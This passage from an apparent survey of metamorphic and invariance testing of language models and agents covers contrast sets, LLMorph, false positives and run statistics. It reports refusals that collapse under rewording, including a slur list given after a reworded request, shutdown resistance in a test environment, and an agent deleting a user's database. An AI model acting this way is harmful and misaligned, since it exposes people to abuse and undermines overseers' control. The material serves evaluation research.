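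Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten data sets, typically spending one to three minutes on each example. Every model did worse on the edited examples than on the originals. On the photograph task, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and the model got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the data sets, with nobody answering examples they had written. On film reviews they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, while BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On a data set about who or what a phrase refers to, the human score fell by 6.8 points, so those edits probably made the questions somewhat harder.

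Counterfactually augmented data resembles the examples used in these tests, but its main purpose is training. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that each expressed the opposite opinion, stayed coherent and changed no more than necessary. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

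A small neural network trained only on the original reviews classified 79.3% of them correctly, but only 55.7% of the rewritten reviews, not much better than guessing. Trained on both, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. The models had probably learned to use words that tend to accompany an opinion without expressing it, such as the name of a film's genre. The rewritten reviews keep those words and reverse the opinion, so the words stop being useful. BERT lost much less accuracy than the small network. A review can also be minimally edited in more than one way. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the positions the workers changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

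An adversarial example is an input edited so that the system changes its answer although the right answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues call this "almost the methodological opposite" of a contrast set. It is much closer to an invariance test, since the right answer stays the same in both. But someone running an invariance test chooses the edit in advance, applies it to many inputs and reports how often the output changes. Someone looking for an adversarial example typically tries edit after edit, guided by the system's responses, until one works, which proves that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

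| Method | Who makes the edit | Should the right answer change? | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | A tester, usually with a script | No | At least one of the two outputs is wrong |
| Directional test | A tester, usually with a script | It may, but only in the stated direction | The output moved the wrong way, or missed the stated target |
| Contrast set | Experts on the data set, by hand | Usually | The system is wrong about a case very close to the original |
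| Counterfactually augmented data | Crowd workers, to fit a new label | Yes | The system may rely on words that only accompany the label |
| Adversarial example | An attacker or a search program | No | At least one input exists that fools the system |

Contrast sets and counterfactual data need a person to decide the new right answer for every edited text. They are excellent tests where someone can do that, but they do not avoid the oracle problem. Invariance tests avoid it as long as the edit does not change the right answer.

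### The spread to current models

The sentiment systems tested in CheckList could return only a label and a score, but researchers have since applied the same approach to models that write paragraphs and programs. *METAL* (2023), an early framework, generated hundreds of relations from templates and applied them to three prominent language models. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers collected.

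The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies published up to the end of April 2026. Of these, 70 use metamorphic testing to examine language models and 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing, for instance by proposing relations. Eleven do both. Few such studies appeared before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the number has grown fastest since 2024.

Of the 70 studies that test models, 63 are about a particular problem or kind of system. Zheng and colleagues sort these into five overlapping groups:

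- **Hallucination**, where a model states something false or unsupported. The tester asks the same question in several ways, or asks about the opposite claim, and looks for contradictions. One tool, Drowzee, derives new facts from a knowledge base by logical rules and turns them into questions.
- **Fairness.** The tester changes a detail such as a person's sex, age or ethnicity. In systems that look up documents before answering, one study found that small demographic changes broke up to a third of the relations.
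- **Robustness**, meaning stability under typos, synonyms and irrelevant additions. In one evaluation of commercial models, subtle edits of this kind reversed more than 30% of yes-or-no answers in some settings.
- **Code.** The tester rewords a programming request and checks that the resulting programs behave alike. Comparing outputs is easier here than with prose, because the tester can run both programs on the same inputs.
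- **Agents and dialogue**, where the tester may compare the final state of a database or website instead of the text.

The survey probably understates how much of this work exists. Its database search required a phrase containing the word "metamorphic", and many researchers run invariance tests without using that word. Zheng and colleagues found some of this work by following citations, which added 17 studies to the 76 they already had.

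*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) stayed closest to the original CheckList. It adapted CheckList's capabilities to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, and used 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o met the expected relation for 84% to 88% of the chat messages, depending on the edit, and Gemini for 74% to 90%. Each of the 50 items is worth two percentage points, so most of the differences between models and capabilities are too small to mean much. Still, the results suggest that large general-purpose models changed their answers under edits much like those that had exposed failures in the systems of 2019.

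### Fairness and safety behaviour

Fairness suits invariance tests because the expectation is easy to state: changing a person's sex should not change an answer that has nothing to do with sex. It is harder to make an edit that changes only the person's sex. Racharak and colleagues report that "The traffic is heavy" went from negative to neutral when it became "She thinks the traffic is heavy", and they suggest gender stereotyping. But the edit also turned a statement of fact into a report of somebody's opinion. "He thinks the traffic is heavy" would have been a more useful comparison. In another case, GPT-4o changed its answer when a question about seating every US Chief Justice on an aeroplane became one about every female Chief Justice. No woman had held that office, so the edited question was about a group with no members.

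Other studies also found effects connected with the user or the context. *StabilityBench* (2026) reports that models did consistently worse on prompts containing proxies for a user's social or demographic group. A language model, rather than people, checked that these prompts kept the same meaning. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) kept the test sentence fixed and varied only the text around it, adding context that should have been uninformative. Every model's outputs changed, and correlations with stereotypes disappeared. Bias measured with isolated sentences may therefore be absent when those sentences appear in a conversation.

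Refusal is the obvious safety behaviour to test. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents that describe how a model behaves and how its developer tested it. They matched the claims with harmful requests from an existing benchmark and reworded each request in many ways. The test is one-sided, because a model fails if it refuses the original request and complies with a reworded one, but not if it does the reverse.

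Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. When the requests were reworded, automatic classifiers flagged many changes from refusal to compliance, but human reviewers confirmed only a small fraction of them. The confirmed cases still contradicted most of the documented claims that the researchers could test this way. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list the most offensive slurs the user could use against black people, but in all five runs it provided a list when asked to tell some unnamed people what slurs "will be used against" Asian Americans. The edit changed both the apparent purpose and the ethnic group, so the case shows that the refusal was fragile but not which change mattered.

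An overall refusal rate would not reveal this fragility. Suppose that two models each refuse 10% of harmless requests. One refuses the same ten requests in every hundred, however the user phrases them. The other refuses one in ten phrasings of every request, so its users can usually get an answer by rewording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, measured contradictory refusals across paraphrases and found that the overall rate could hide such differences, and that in some cases a stricter model was no less consistent.

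The most thorough of these studies, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), placed nine frontier models in three simulated jobs where the model had to act or hold back and people could reasonably defend either choice. In one, a technical-support agent has instructions to recommend a better plan to customers whose current plan does not suit them. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost.

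The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words. They also varied one fact in five steps. In the support scenario, they raised the price of the upgrade from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model and recorded how often the model took the action.

Rewording the scenario is an invariance test, with a rate of behaviour in place of a single output. Rates vary by chance, so Libert and colleagues subtract the variation that chance alone would produce. If $\hat p_k$ is the rate under wording *k* and $\bar p$ is the average over the five wordings, the remaining variance at one price is

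$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2-\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{100}\right)$$

For example, if the model recommends the upgrade in 40, 50, 50, 50 and 60 out of 100 runs for five wordings, the first term is 0.005, of which chance accounts for 0.0025. The remaining 0.0025 corresponds to a typical difference between wordings of about five percentage points.

Raising the price is close to a directional test. Libert and colleagues do not specify whether the rate should rise or fall, since that depends on one's moral views, but they require that it not reverse direction as the price increases. A model fails if it recommends the upgrade at a low price, declines it at a medium price and recommends it again at a high price.

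No model was consistent across all three scenarios, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points, from almost always to almost never. With 100 runs per wording, chance cannot explain that difference. A shift this large was not typical, however, and models may be less consistent on dilemmas than on actions that are plainly wrong.

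### Harm that is perfectly consistent

Invariance and directional tests detect inconsistency, so they can miss a system that is consistently wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that checks for hallucination miss a model that repeats the same false statement however the question is phrased. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether irrelevant details change the moral features a model picks out, reaches a similar view. Its method reliably detects failures of invariance, but a high similarity score is harder to interpret. The paper therefore recommends occasionally checking the quality of the original answers.

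Suppose the support agent recommends the upgrade to the confused customer in every run, under every wording and at every price, even when it costs half the customer's monthly pension. The agent is perfectly stable, because rewording never changes what it does. Its recommendation rate is constant, so it never reverses direction. The agent is also decisive, a third property that Libert and colleagues measure, which means that it does not behave as if it were tossing a coin.

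Only their fourth property could count against it. For this property, they also ran versions of each scenario in which everyone involved agrees on what the agent should do, for example because the company has ruled out such sales to vulnerable customers, and checked whether the model did it. These versions work like minimum functionality tests because someone has decided the right answer beforehand. A model that obeyed the company's rule when it was stated, but sold the upgrade every time when no rule was stated, would score perfectly on all four properties.

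## Edits that are supposed to leave the meaning unchanged

A sine program that violates sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* certainly has a fault, because the equation is a theorem. No theorem guarantees that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so a test that expects the same label for a customer's complaint and its paraphrase depends on a person's judgement, or a program's estimate, that the two mean the same. If they don't, a system can label both correctly and still fail the test.

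Edits meant to preserve meaning often change it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence do change its meaning, and instead added sentences to a passage. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) examined test cases from four techniques, including CheckList, and found that 44% were false alarms. One edit turned "a frustrating patchwork" into "a sparkling patchwork" but kept the negative label. Another changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about an iPhone.

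### The LLMorph study

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how well the method works on language models. They reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language systems, and collected the 191 relations mentioned earlier, which cover 24 tasks. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent. The next most common kind requires them to differ, for instance after the tester adds a negation.

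The researchers ran their tool, LLMorph, with its 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Newer models have since replaced all three. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. With 1,000 examples per task, this came to 561,267 test groups, each containing a source input and its follow-up inputs. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as adding random spaces. The researchers prompted Hermes 2, one of the models under test, to make paraphrases and other complex edits, and did not formally check the quality of those edits.

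They also needed a rule for deciding whether two free-text answers were equivalent. A small language model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers computed how closely the two lists matched. Pairs with a similarity above 0.8 counted as equivalent, those below 0.4 as different, and those in between as neither. The researchers chose these thresholds after inspecting preliminary results by hand, at the points that kept 75% of the true positives. The similarity score therefore becomes part of the oracle, as Terragni later acknowledged.

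On average, 18% of the test groups violated their metamorphic relation. The rate was close to zero for some metamorphic relations and 80% for one. That one swaps two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and expects the model to return the opposite relationship. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%.

The data sets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with ordinary labelled tests. The labels cover only the source inputs.

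| | Source output right | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

According to the labels, the source output was wrong in about 37% of groups, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those. A model that misreads the original often misreads the edited version in the same way. Some outputs labelled wrong were probably acceptable, because the relation-naming task can have more than one right answer. In another 11% of groups, the relation failed although the source output was right. Cho and colleagues count these as faults that the labels missed, since the follow-up output was probably wrong. Some must be false positives, but the table cannot show how many.

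For *LLMORPH*, the paper on the tool, three of the researchers read a sample of violations to find out how many were real. They drew three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, for a maximum of 972. The sample size is given as 967 in the results section but 937 in the introduction. Of these violations, 62% were real faults and 38% were false positives. The share of false positives ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Because the sample gives rare and common violations equal weight, multiplying 18% by 62% would not give a reliable overall fault rate.

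Cho and colleagues also gathered false positive rates from earlier tests of language systems, mostly translation software. The rates ranged from 0% to 57%, so language models do not seem to have made the problem worse. But false positives remain a problem even though a language model can now write the paraphrases.

### Causes of false positives

The most common cause of false positives was the edit itself. The tool misspelled a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" to produce "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and a model is hardly at fault for not understanding that. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) had found something similar with older reading-comprehension systems, where edits that changed the meaning accounted for 55% of the false positives.

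Comparing the outputs also produced false positives. In question answering, 31% of the false positives arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with a differently worded equivalent. In the relation task, 24% arose because more than one answer was correct, as when Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another caused no such difficulty, because the model had to choose one of three fixed labels.

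Repeating a test does not filter out violations caused by a bad edit. Cho and colleagues ran every violating group ten times in total. Among the violations they had classified by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty edit appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. A misspelling introduced by an edit stays in the input on every run, however the model samples its answer. A violation that recurs is therefore no more likely to be genuine, and may be less so.

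Testers can try to filter out bad edits automatically. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained for a single task. Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed one model's prediction in 17.57% of cases. After filters removed the edits that seemed to alter the meaning or spoil the grammar, only 1.71% remained. The real rate is probably in between, because the filters were strict. In a separate check, human annotators thought the label was still right for 66 of the 108 edits that the meaning filter had rejected.

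The annotators did not provide a firm standard either, since their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their judgments also depend on what they are told to look for. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) instructed them to treat partly equivalent sentences as having the same meaning. One of its sample answers equates "Marriage equality law passed in Rhode Island" with a message congratulating the state on being the tenth to pass such a law. That is reasonable for a test of topic, but not for a test of sentiment, since only the second sentence expresses approval. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed a stricter rule, in which people rate whether the edit preserved the meaning and the average rating must be at least 4 out of 5. A tester who switches from one rule to the other will report a different violation rate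 for the same system.

Some kinds of edit preserve meaning much more reliably than others. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) used a language model to judge whether edits from an IBM tool kept the meaning. The model judged that formatting changes did so every time, and changes to words 74% of the time. When the tool put a persona or an emotional appeal in front of a request, the model often judged the result to be a different message. The model was also fallible. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

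### Edits to the prompt

In LLMorph, an input consists of the text to be processed and the instructions for processing it. LLMorph edits only the text, and Cho and colleagues set aside edits to the instructions as a separate topic. That makes sense for a company that labels reviews, because the company writes the instructions once and the reviews keep changing.

An investigator replaying an incident edits the part that LLMorph held fixed, such as the agent's instructions or what it has been told about its situation. The 62% figure is therefore of little use for estimating how many apparent violations in a replay would be real.

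There is some evidence that models are more sensitive to changes in how a prompt is arranged than to small changes in its details. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Small changes to a post, such as different weather that day, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. On a sample of 100 posts, two changes that added no facts about the conflict had larger effects. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, altered 22.5% of the verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%.

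### Four difficult edits

If a tester replaces "good" with "excellent" in a review, a system that only chooses between positive and negative should give the same answer, but a system that returns a score may well return a higher one. The same edit therefore belongs in an invariance test for the first system and a directional test for the second, a point that Cho and colleagues make about "great" and "superb". Chen and Besenk weaken the praise instead. They change "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" to say that the acting was good, and treat the two versions as equivalent, but weaker praise could make a mixed review negative overall. Another of their examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which changes the verdict.

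A new name can carry information about sex, ethnicity or nationality. Fairness tests change names for that reason, but in other cases the correct answer depends on the new information. One false alarm that Huang and colleagues describe involved the sentence "British action wouldn't have mattered", which contradicts the claim that British action would have made a big difference. The edit changed "British" to "Welsh" only in the first sentence, which removed the contradiction. A system that advises on visas should also respond to an applicant's nationality, but it should not guess that nationality from a name.

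Instructions are harder to reword without changing their meaning. "Do not change anything without permission" and "Please check with me before making changes" would pass as paraphrases in most conversations, but the second sounds more like a request than a prohibition. If an agent deletes a database only under the second wording, an investigator might call its behaviour unstable, or might conclude that it responded to a weaker instruction. The wording of an instruction can have a large effect on behaviour. In one test environment where models had resisted being shut down, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt stated clearly that complying with shutdown took priority.

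Shortening a prompt can remove a reason for acting. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) shortened science problems on the condition that everything needed for the solution stayed in. They could check this because each of their 19 problems came with a worked solution, which an agent's task rarely has. The sentence "the client is waiting for this tonight" is not needed to complete the work, but it is a reason to hurry. An agent that takes fewer risks without it may be behaving sensibly in both versions.

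The same study shows how easily a doubtful edit can be treated as safe. In the abstract, de Zarzà and colleagues describe all eight edits as preserving the meaning, but in the method section they acknowledge that one of them, which adds contrasts with other scenarios, does not strictly preserve it. This was the edit that disturbed every family of models, and they present the result as a fundamental limitation of the models.

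### The oracle problem in the choice of relation

These cases support an objection to the whole method:

1. A violation reveals a fault only if the relation is necessary, so that every correct system satisfies it.
2. An invariance relation is necessary only if correct behaviour is the same before and after the edit. A directional relation is necessary only if correct behaviour moves in the stated direction, or at least not against it.
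3. The definition of the sine function settles this for sines. For language, somebody has to judge whether the things that the edit changed have any bearing on what the system should do.
4. To judge that, a person needs a view of what correct behaviour depends on.
5. Testers use metamorphic relations because they have no reliable way to decide what correct behaviour is.

If all five are true, then to choose a relation testers need some of the knowledge they lack, so the oracle problem now applies to choosing relations rather than checking outputs.

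The usual reply accepts the premises but denies that the two problems are equally hard. Let *c*(*x*) be the correct behaviour for an input *x*, and *e*(*x*) the edited input. An oracle for outputs has to determine *c*(*x*). An invariance test needs only

$$c(e(x)) = c(x)$$

and a person can be sure of this without knowing either side. As Terragni puts it, engineers who do not know the right answer often know how it should change.

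An example in *LLMORPH* illustrates the reply. GPT-4o received a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say, using only the passage, what features glaciers form. It answered "unknown". After the tool added some extra spaces, it answered "cirque". The developers consider "unknown" correct because the passage does not say what features glaciers form. Someone who knows that glaciers carve cirques might prefer "cirque", but could still agree with the developers that extra spaces should not change the answer.

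The manual check in the LLMorph study also supports the reply, at least for ordinary language tasks. Of the 967 violations, the researchers blamed only one on a relation that made no sense for the input. People could agree on the relations, partly because Cho and colleagues had favoured ones that were common and easy to understand. Most of the problems came from carrying out the edits and comparing the answers. Testing therefore takes more work than it seems to, because any one of a million automatic edits may go wrong.

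### Moral judgements and agents

Some relations are as easy to agree on for moral questions as for other subjects. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a benchmark that presents 680 highly ambiguous moral choices and checks whether a model's verdict stays the same when the order of the options is reversed. People can agree that the order should not matter without resolving the dilemmas.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* applies the same idea to irrelevant details, using 1,000 invented cases. Two experts examined a sample of only 30 edited cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Some of the additions would have mattered morally in other circumstances, so the experts had to use moral judgement to rule them out. The method also assumes that models do well on the unedited cases, based on earlier comparisons with human answers. It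 therefore still needs an oracle, though much less of one than a direct test would.

It is harder to agree that an edit leaves the meaning unchanged when it changes who is speaking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had posts from the Reddit forum retold without the forum's style, in the first or third person. Two reviewers checked 100 of the study's edited posts and found that all of them preserved the core conflict. Yet the retellings changed 24.3% of the verdicts, far more than repetition alone did. The researchers conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally significant, and perhaps models should. People describing their own quarrels tend to choose the facts that suit them, and careful readers allow for that. In the third person, the same claims read like established facts. The reviewers' agreement that the conflict was the same therefore doesn't establish that nothing relevant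 had changed.

Other edits in the study added a sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a verdict may reasonably change in response to such new evidence. Whether past behaviour should count against someone in a present quarrel is a moral question, and people who answer it differently will disagree about whether the verdict should change.

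The equation above assumes that each input has one correct behaviour, but in a dilemma two choices can both be defensible. An irrelevant edit leaves both defensible, so a model that switches from one to the other has not necessarily been wrong either time. A tester can still object to the inconsistency, for example because similar customers should get similar treatment, but that is a separate standard and needs its own justification.

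For agents, the easiest metamorphic relations to define concern the final result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two requests as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same state, such as a booked meeting, whatever the agent does along the way. This works well for checking whether an agent can do its job, but badly for detecting harm, which may occur in the intermediate steps. For example, an agent that searches a colleague's private messages to find a free hour leaves the same calendar entry as one that asks the colleague. Whether an agent should act at all can also depend on how urgent the task is, who authorised it and whom it would affect. Editing any of these details may change what the agent ought to do, and people will disagree about how much.

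The problem is smaller when everyone agrees that an act is wrong both before and after the edit, as with deleting the Replit user's database. The investigator can then make edits that plainly matter and measure how often the deletion happens with and without them. But each edit still has to change only what the investigator thinks it changes. If a shorter prompt omits the deadline and also softens the prohibition, and deletions become more frequent, the investigator can't tell which change was responsible.

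## Random outputs and long agent runs

A tester who runs the system only once before an edit and once after can draw the wrong conclusion, even if the edit is perfect. Suppose that an agent deletes a database in 30% of its runs, and that an edit to its instructions doesn't change this rate. One original run and one edited run will still have different outcomes 42% of the time, because there is a 21% chance each that only the original run or only the edited run deletes the database. The tester can also miss a real effect. If an edit raises the rate from 10% to 50%, the two runs will have the same outcome half the time.

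For a system like this, the relation has to hold between probabilities instead of single outputs. If *x* is the original input, *e*(*x*) the edited one and *b* a behaviour such as the deletion, an invariance test requires

$$\Pr[b \mid e(x)] = \Pr[b \mid x]$$

One pair of runs can neither refute nor support this equation. Zheng and colleagues report that studies of language models often rely on one or a few runs, and they call for repeating runs and comparing whole distributions.

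### Statistical metamorphic testing

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed such a method in 2007 and called it statistical metamorphic testing. As Segura and colleagues describe it, the tester runs the program many times on the source input and many times on the follow-up input, then compares the two sets of outputs with a statistical test. Guderlei and Mayer tried it with one relation on one program with planted faults. Other researchers later used it to find faults in a health care simulation.

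In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, Yoo applied the method to a program that selects features for a company's next software release. The program takes the cost and value of each feature and searches for the most valuable set within a budget. It starts from a random selection and makes random changes, so two runs may end with different sets. The order of the features in the list should not matter, so Yoo shuffled it, ran the program repeatedly on both the original and shuffled lists, and tested whether the solutions were equally valuable on average.

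Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) point out in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* that equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions. A program that always returns 5 has the same average as one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. This problem does not arise for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether an agent deleted a database, because the rate of "yes" describes the whole distribution.

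Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, dealt with a different source of randomness when they tested two neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random values, so a network trained twice on the same data gives slightly different predictions. The researchers trained each network several times and compared the results statistically, and their seven relations exposed 85.71% of the faults they had planted. Fixing the random starting values would not reliably have removed the variation, because graphics processors can also introduce it. It would also have meant testing the software under conditions its developers don't normally use.

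### Variation at temperature zero

Testers of language models face the same two problems if they try to switch the randomness off. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The output can still vary because computers round each sum, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the software picks.

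Providers process requests from many users in batches, and batch size can change how the computer divides up the arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as a main reason the same prompt gets different answers. Special software can make the outputs identical, but it has drawbacks. Providers may also update a model without changing its name, and no setting can prevent this.

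*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how these numerical effects change token probabilities. The changes were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so an exact repeat is least likely where the model had several plausible ways to continue.

The effect on agents can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with each of two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. They ran each combination on 500 programming tasks ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero, for 60,000 task attempts in all. At temperature zero, one model using the same scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. Scores varied at least as much at zero as at the usual temperature in all six combinations.

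Temperature zero also made one agent much worse. With the simpler scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. An investigator who replays an incident at temperature zero to reduce noise may therefore measure a different rate from the original system's.

### What a small number of runs can show

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 6 of 20 original runs and 2 of 20 edited runs. The harm seems to have fallen from 30% to 10%. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide the 8 harmful runs at least this unevenly between the two groups:

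$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{2}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{8-k}}{\binom{40}{8}} \approx 0.24$$

Chance would do so about 24% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the investigator cannot conclude that the edit changed the behaviour.

The investigator also cannot conclude that the edit made no difference. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 43 percentage points to a rise of about 5. If the edit really had cut the rate from 30% to 10%, removing two-thirds of the harm, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference at the 5% level only about one time in four.

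Testers can easily mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of invariance. Yoo's procedure returns "pass" whenever the statistical test fails to reject equality, so it would pass this agent. Guderlei and colleagues distinguish two errors, rejecting a correct program and passing a faulty one, and consider the second much more serious. Some earlier researchers had guarded against the second error by starting from the hypothesis that the program was wrong and passing it only if the data let them reject that hypothesis.

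Equivalence testing applies this reversal to a difference between two rates. The investigator first decides how large a difference would matter, say 10 percentage points, and starts from the assumption that the rates differ by at least that much. The data must then rule out both a rise and a fall of that size. If both rates are really 30%, the number of runs needed in each group is about

$$n \approx \frac{2(0.3)(0.7)(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 360$$

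The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly declaring the rates equivalent, and the 1.282 gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the rates are equal. A margin of 5 points would take about 1,440 runs in each group. Identical results from small groups are weak evidence of equivalence. If the agent caused harm in 6 of 20 runs both before and after the edit, the test's 90% interval for the difference would extend about 24 points either side of zero.

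Rare behaviour raises a similar difficulty. If an agent never causes harm in 60 runs, its harm rate could still be almost 5%, because an agent with a rate of 4.9% would get through 60 runs without harm about one time in twenty. Sixty runs would miss a behaviour with a 1% rate more often than not. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs 299 runs, since 299 is the smallest *n* for which

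$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

Testing more relations raises the chance that at least one will appear violated when it isn't. Suppose a tester checks 36 relations, the number LLMorph implements, on a system that satisfies all of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. A stricter standard for each test reduces this risk, but detecting real effects then takes more runs.

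De Zarzà and colleagues compared seven models, which make 21 pairs, and list ten pairs as significantly different in robustness at the 5% level. They do not mention correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides 5% by that number, which gives about 0.24%, and only two of the ten results meet that standard. The researchers also ran each version of each problem only once, at a temperature of 0.7, and acknowledge that this does not capture the full range of a model's behaviour. Some of the models that seemed sensitive to edits may instead vary a lot from run to run.

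More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they do not correct for a bad edit, because every run includes the unintended change.

### How small differences grow

An agent's early steps become part of the input for its later ones, so a small difference near the start can affect everything that follows. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that runs can diverge because a tool returned something slightly different, even when the model always picks the most probable token.

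Bjarnason and colleagues looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. Across their experiments, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

In one example at temperature zero, a model had to add a method to a component of Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

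Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that led step by step to opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but two transcripts are not enough to prove it. Proof would require many replays from each version of the sentence.

Runs may also differ in wording long before they differ in action. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) recorded the step at which repeated runs first took different actions. This was the second step in 50.5% of tasks with Llama 3.1 70B, but in only 4% to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

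The number of decisions in a run also affects how much results vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple tasks in one. It attributes this to complex tasks having more points where runs can split, such as choosing which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation.

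This affects where an investigator should start a replay. Suppose only one full run in ten reaches a point where the agent can use a live database, and the agent then deletes the database half the time. The deletion rate is 5% for full runs and 50% for replays that begin at that point. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, the investigator needs 59 full runs but only 5 replays from the later point. The shorter replays take much less compute, but they do not show how often the agent reaches that point.

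### What counts as the same behaviour

Two long runs almost never match word for word, so an investigator has to decide which differences to ignore. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that agents are much more consistent in the sequence of tools they call than in the arguments (the details of each call) they give those tools.

If that is right, comparing only tool names would make agents look more consistent than they are, and could hide the difference that matters. Both Django runs began with the same command-line tool and search program, and only the search location differed. Similarly, an agent that deletes a temporary copy of a database may call the same tools in the same order as one that deletes the live version.

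*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) suggests a more practical standard for business processes, which is whether the runs differ in anything that matters to the process. After an incident, the harm is what matters, but investigators can define it in several ways. Suppose that an agent deletes the database in three of 20 runs, tries to delete it but lacks permission in four others, and asks the user to approve the deletion in another two. The rate is 15% if investigators count only completed deletions, 35% if they include failed attempts, and 45% if they also include requests. Any of these definitions could be reasonable, but investigators who choose one after seeing the results can pick whichever makes an edit look important or harmless, which amounts to running several tests and reporting one.

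### Experiments with agents

Mehta's experiment measured consistency without editing the questions. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question required facts from more than one document, and the models could search for documents, open one or submit an answer. Newer models have since replaced all four.

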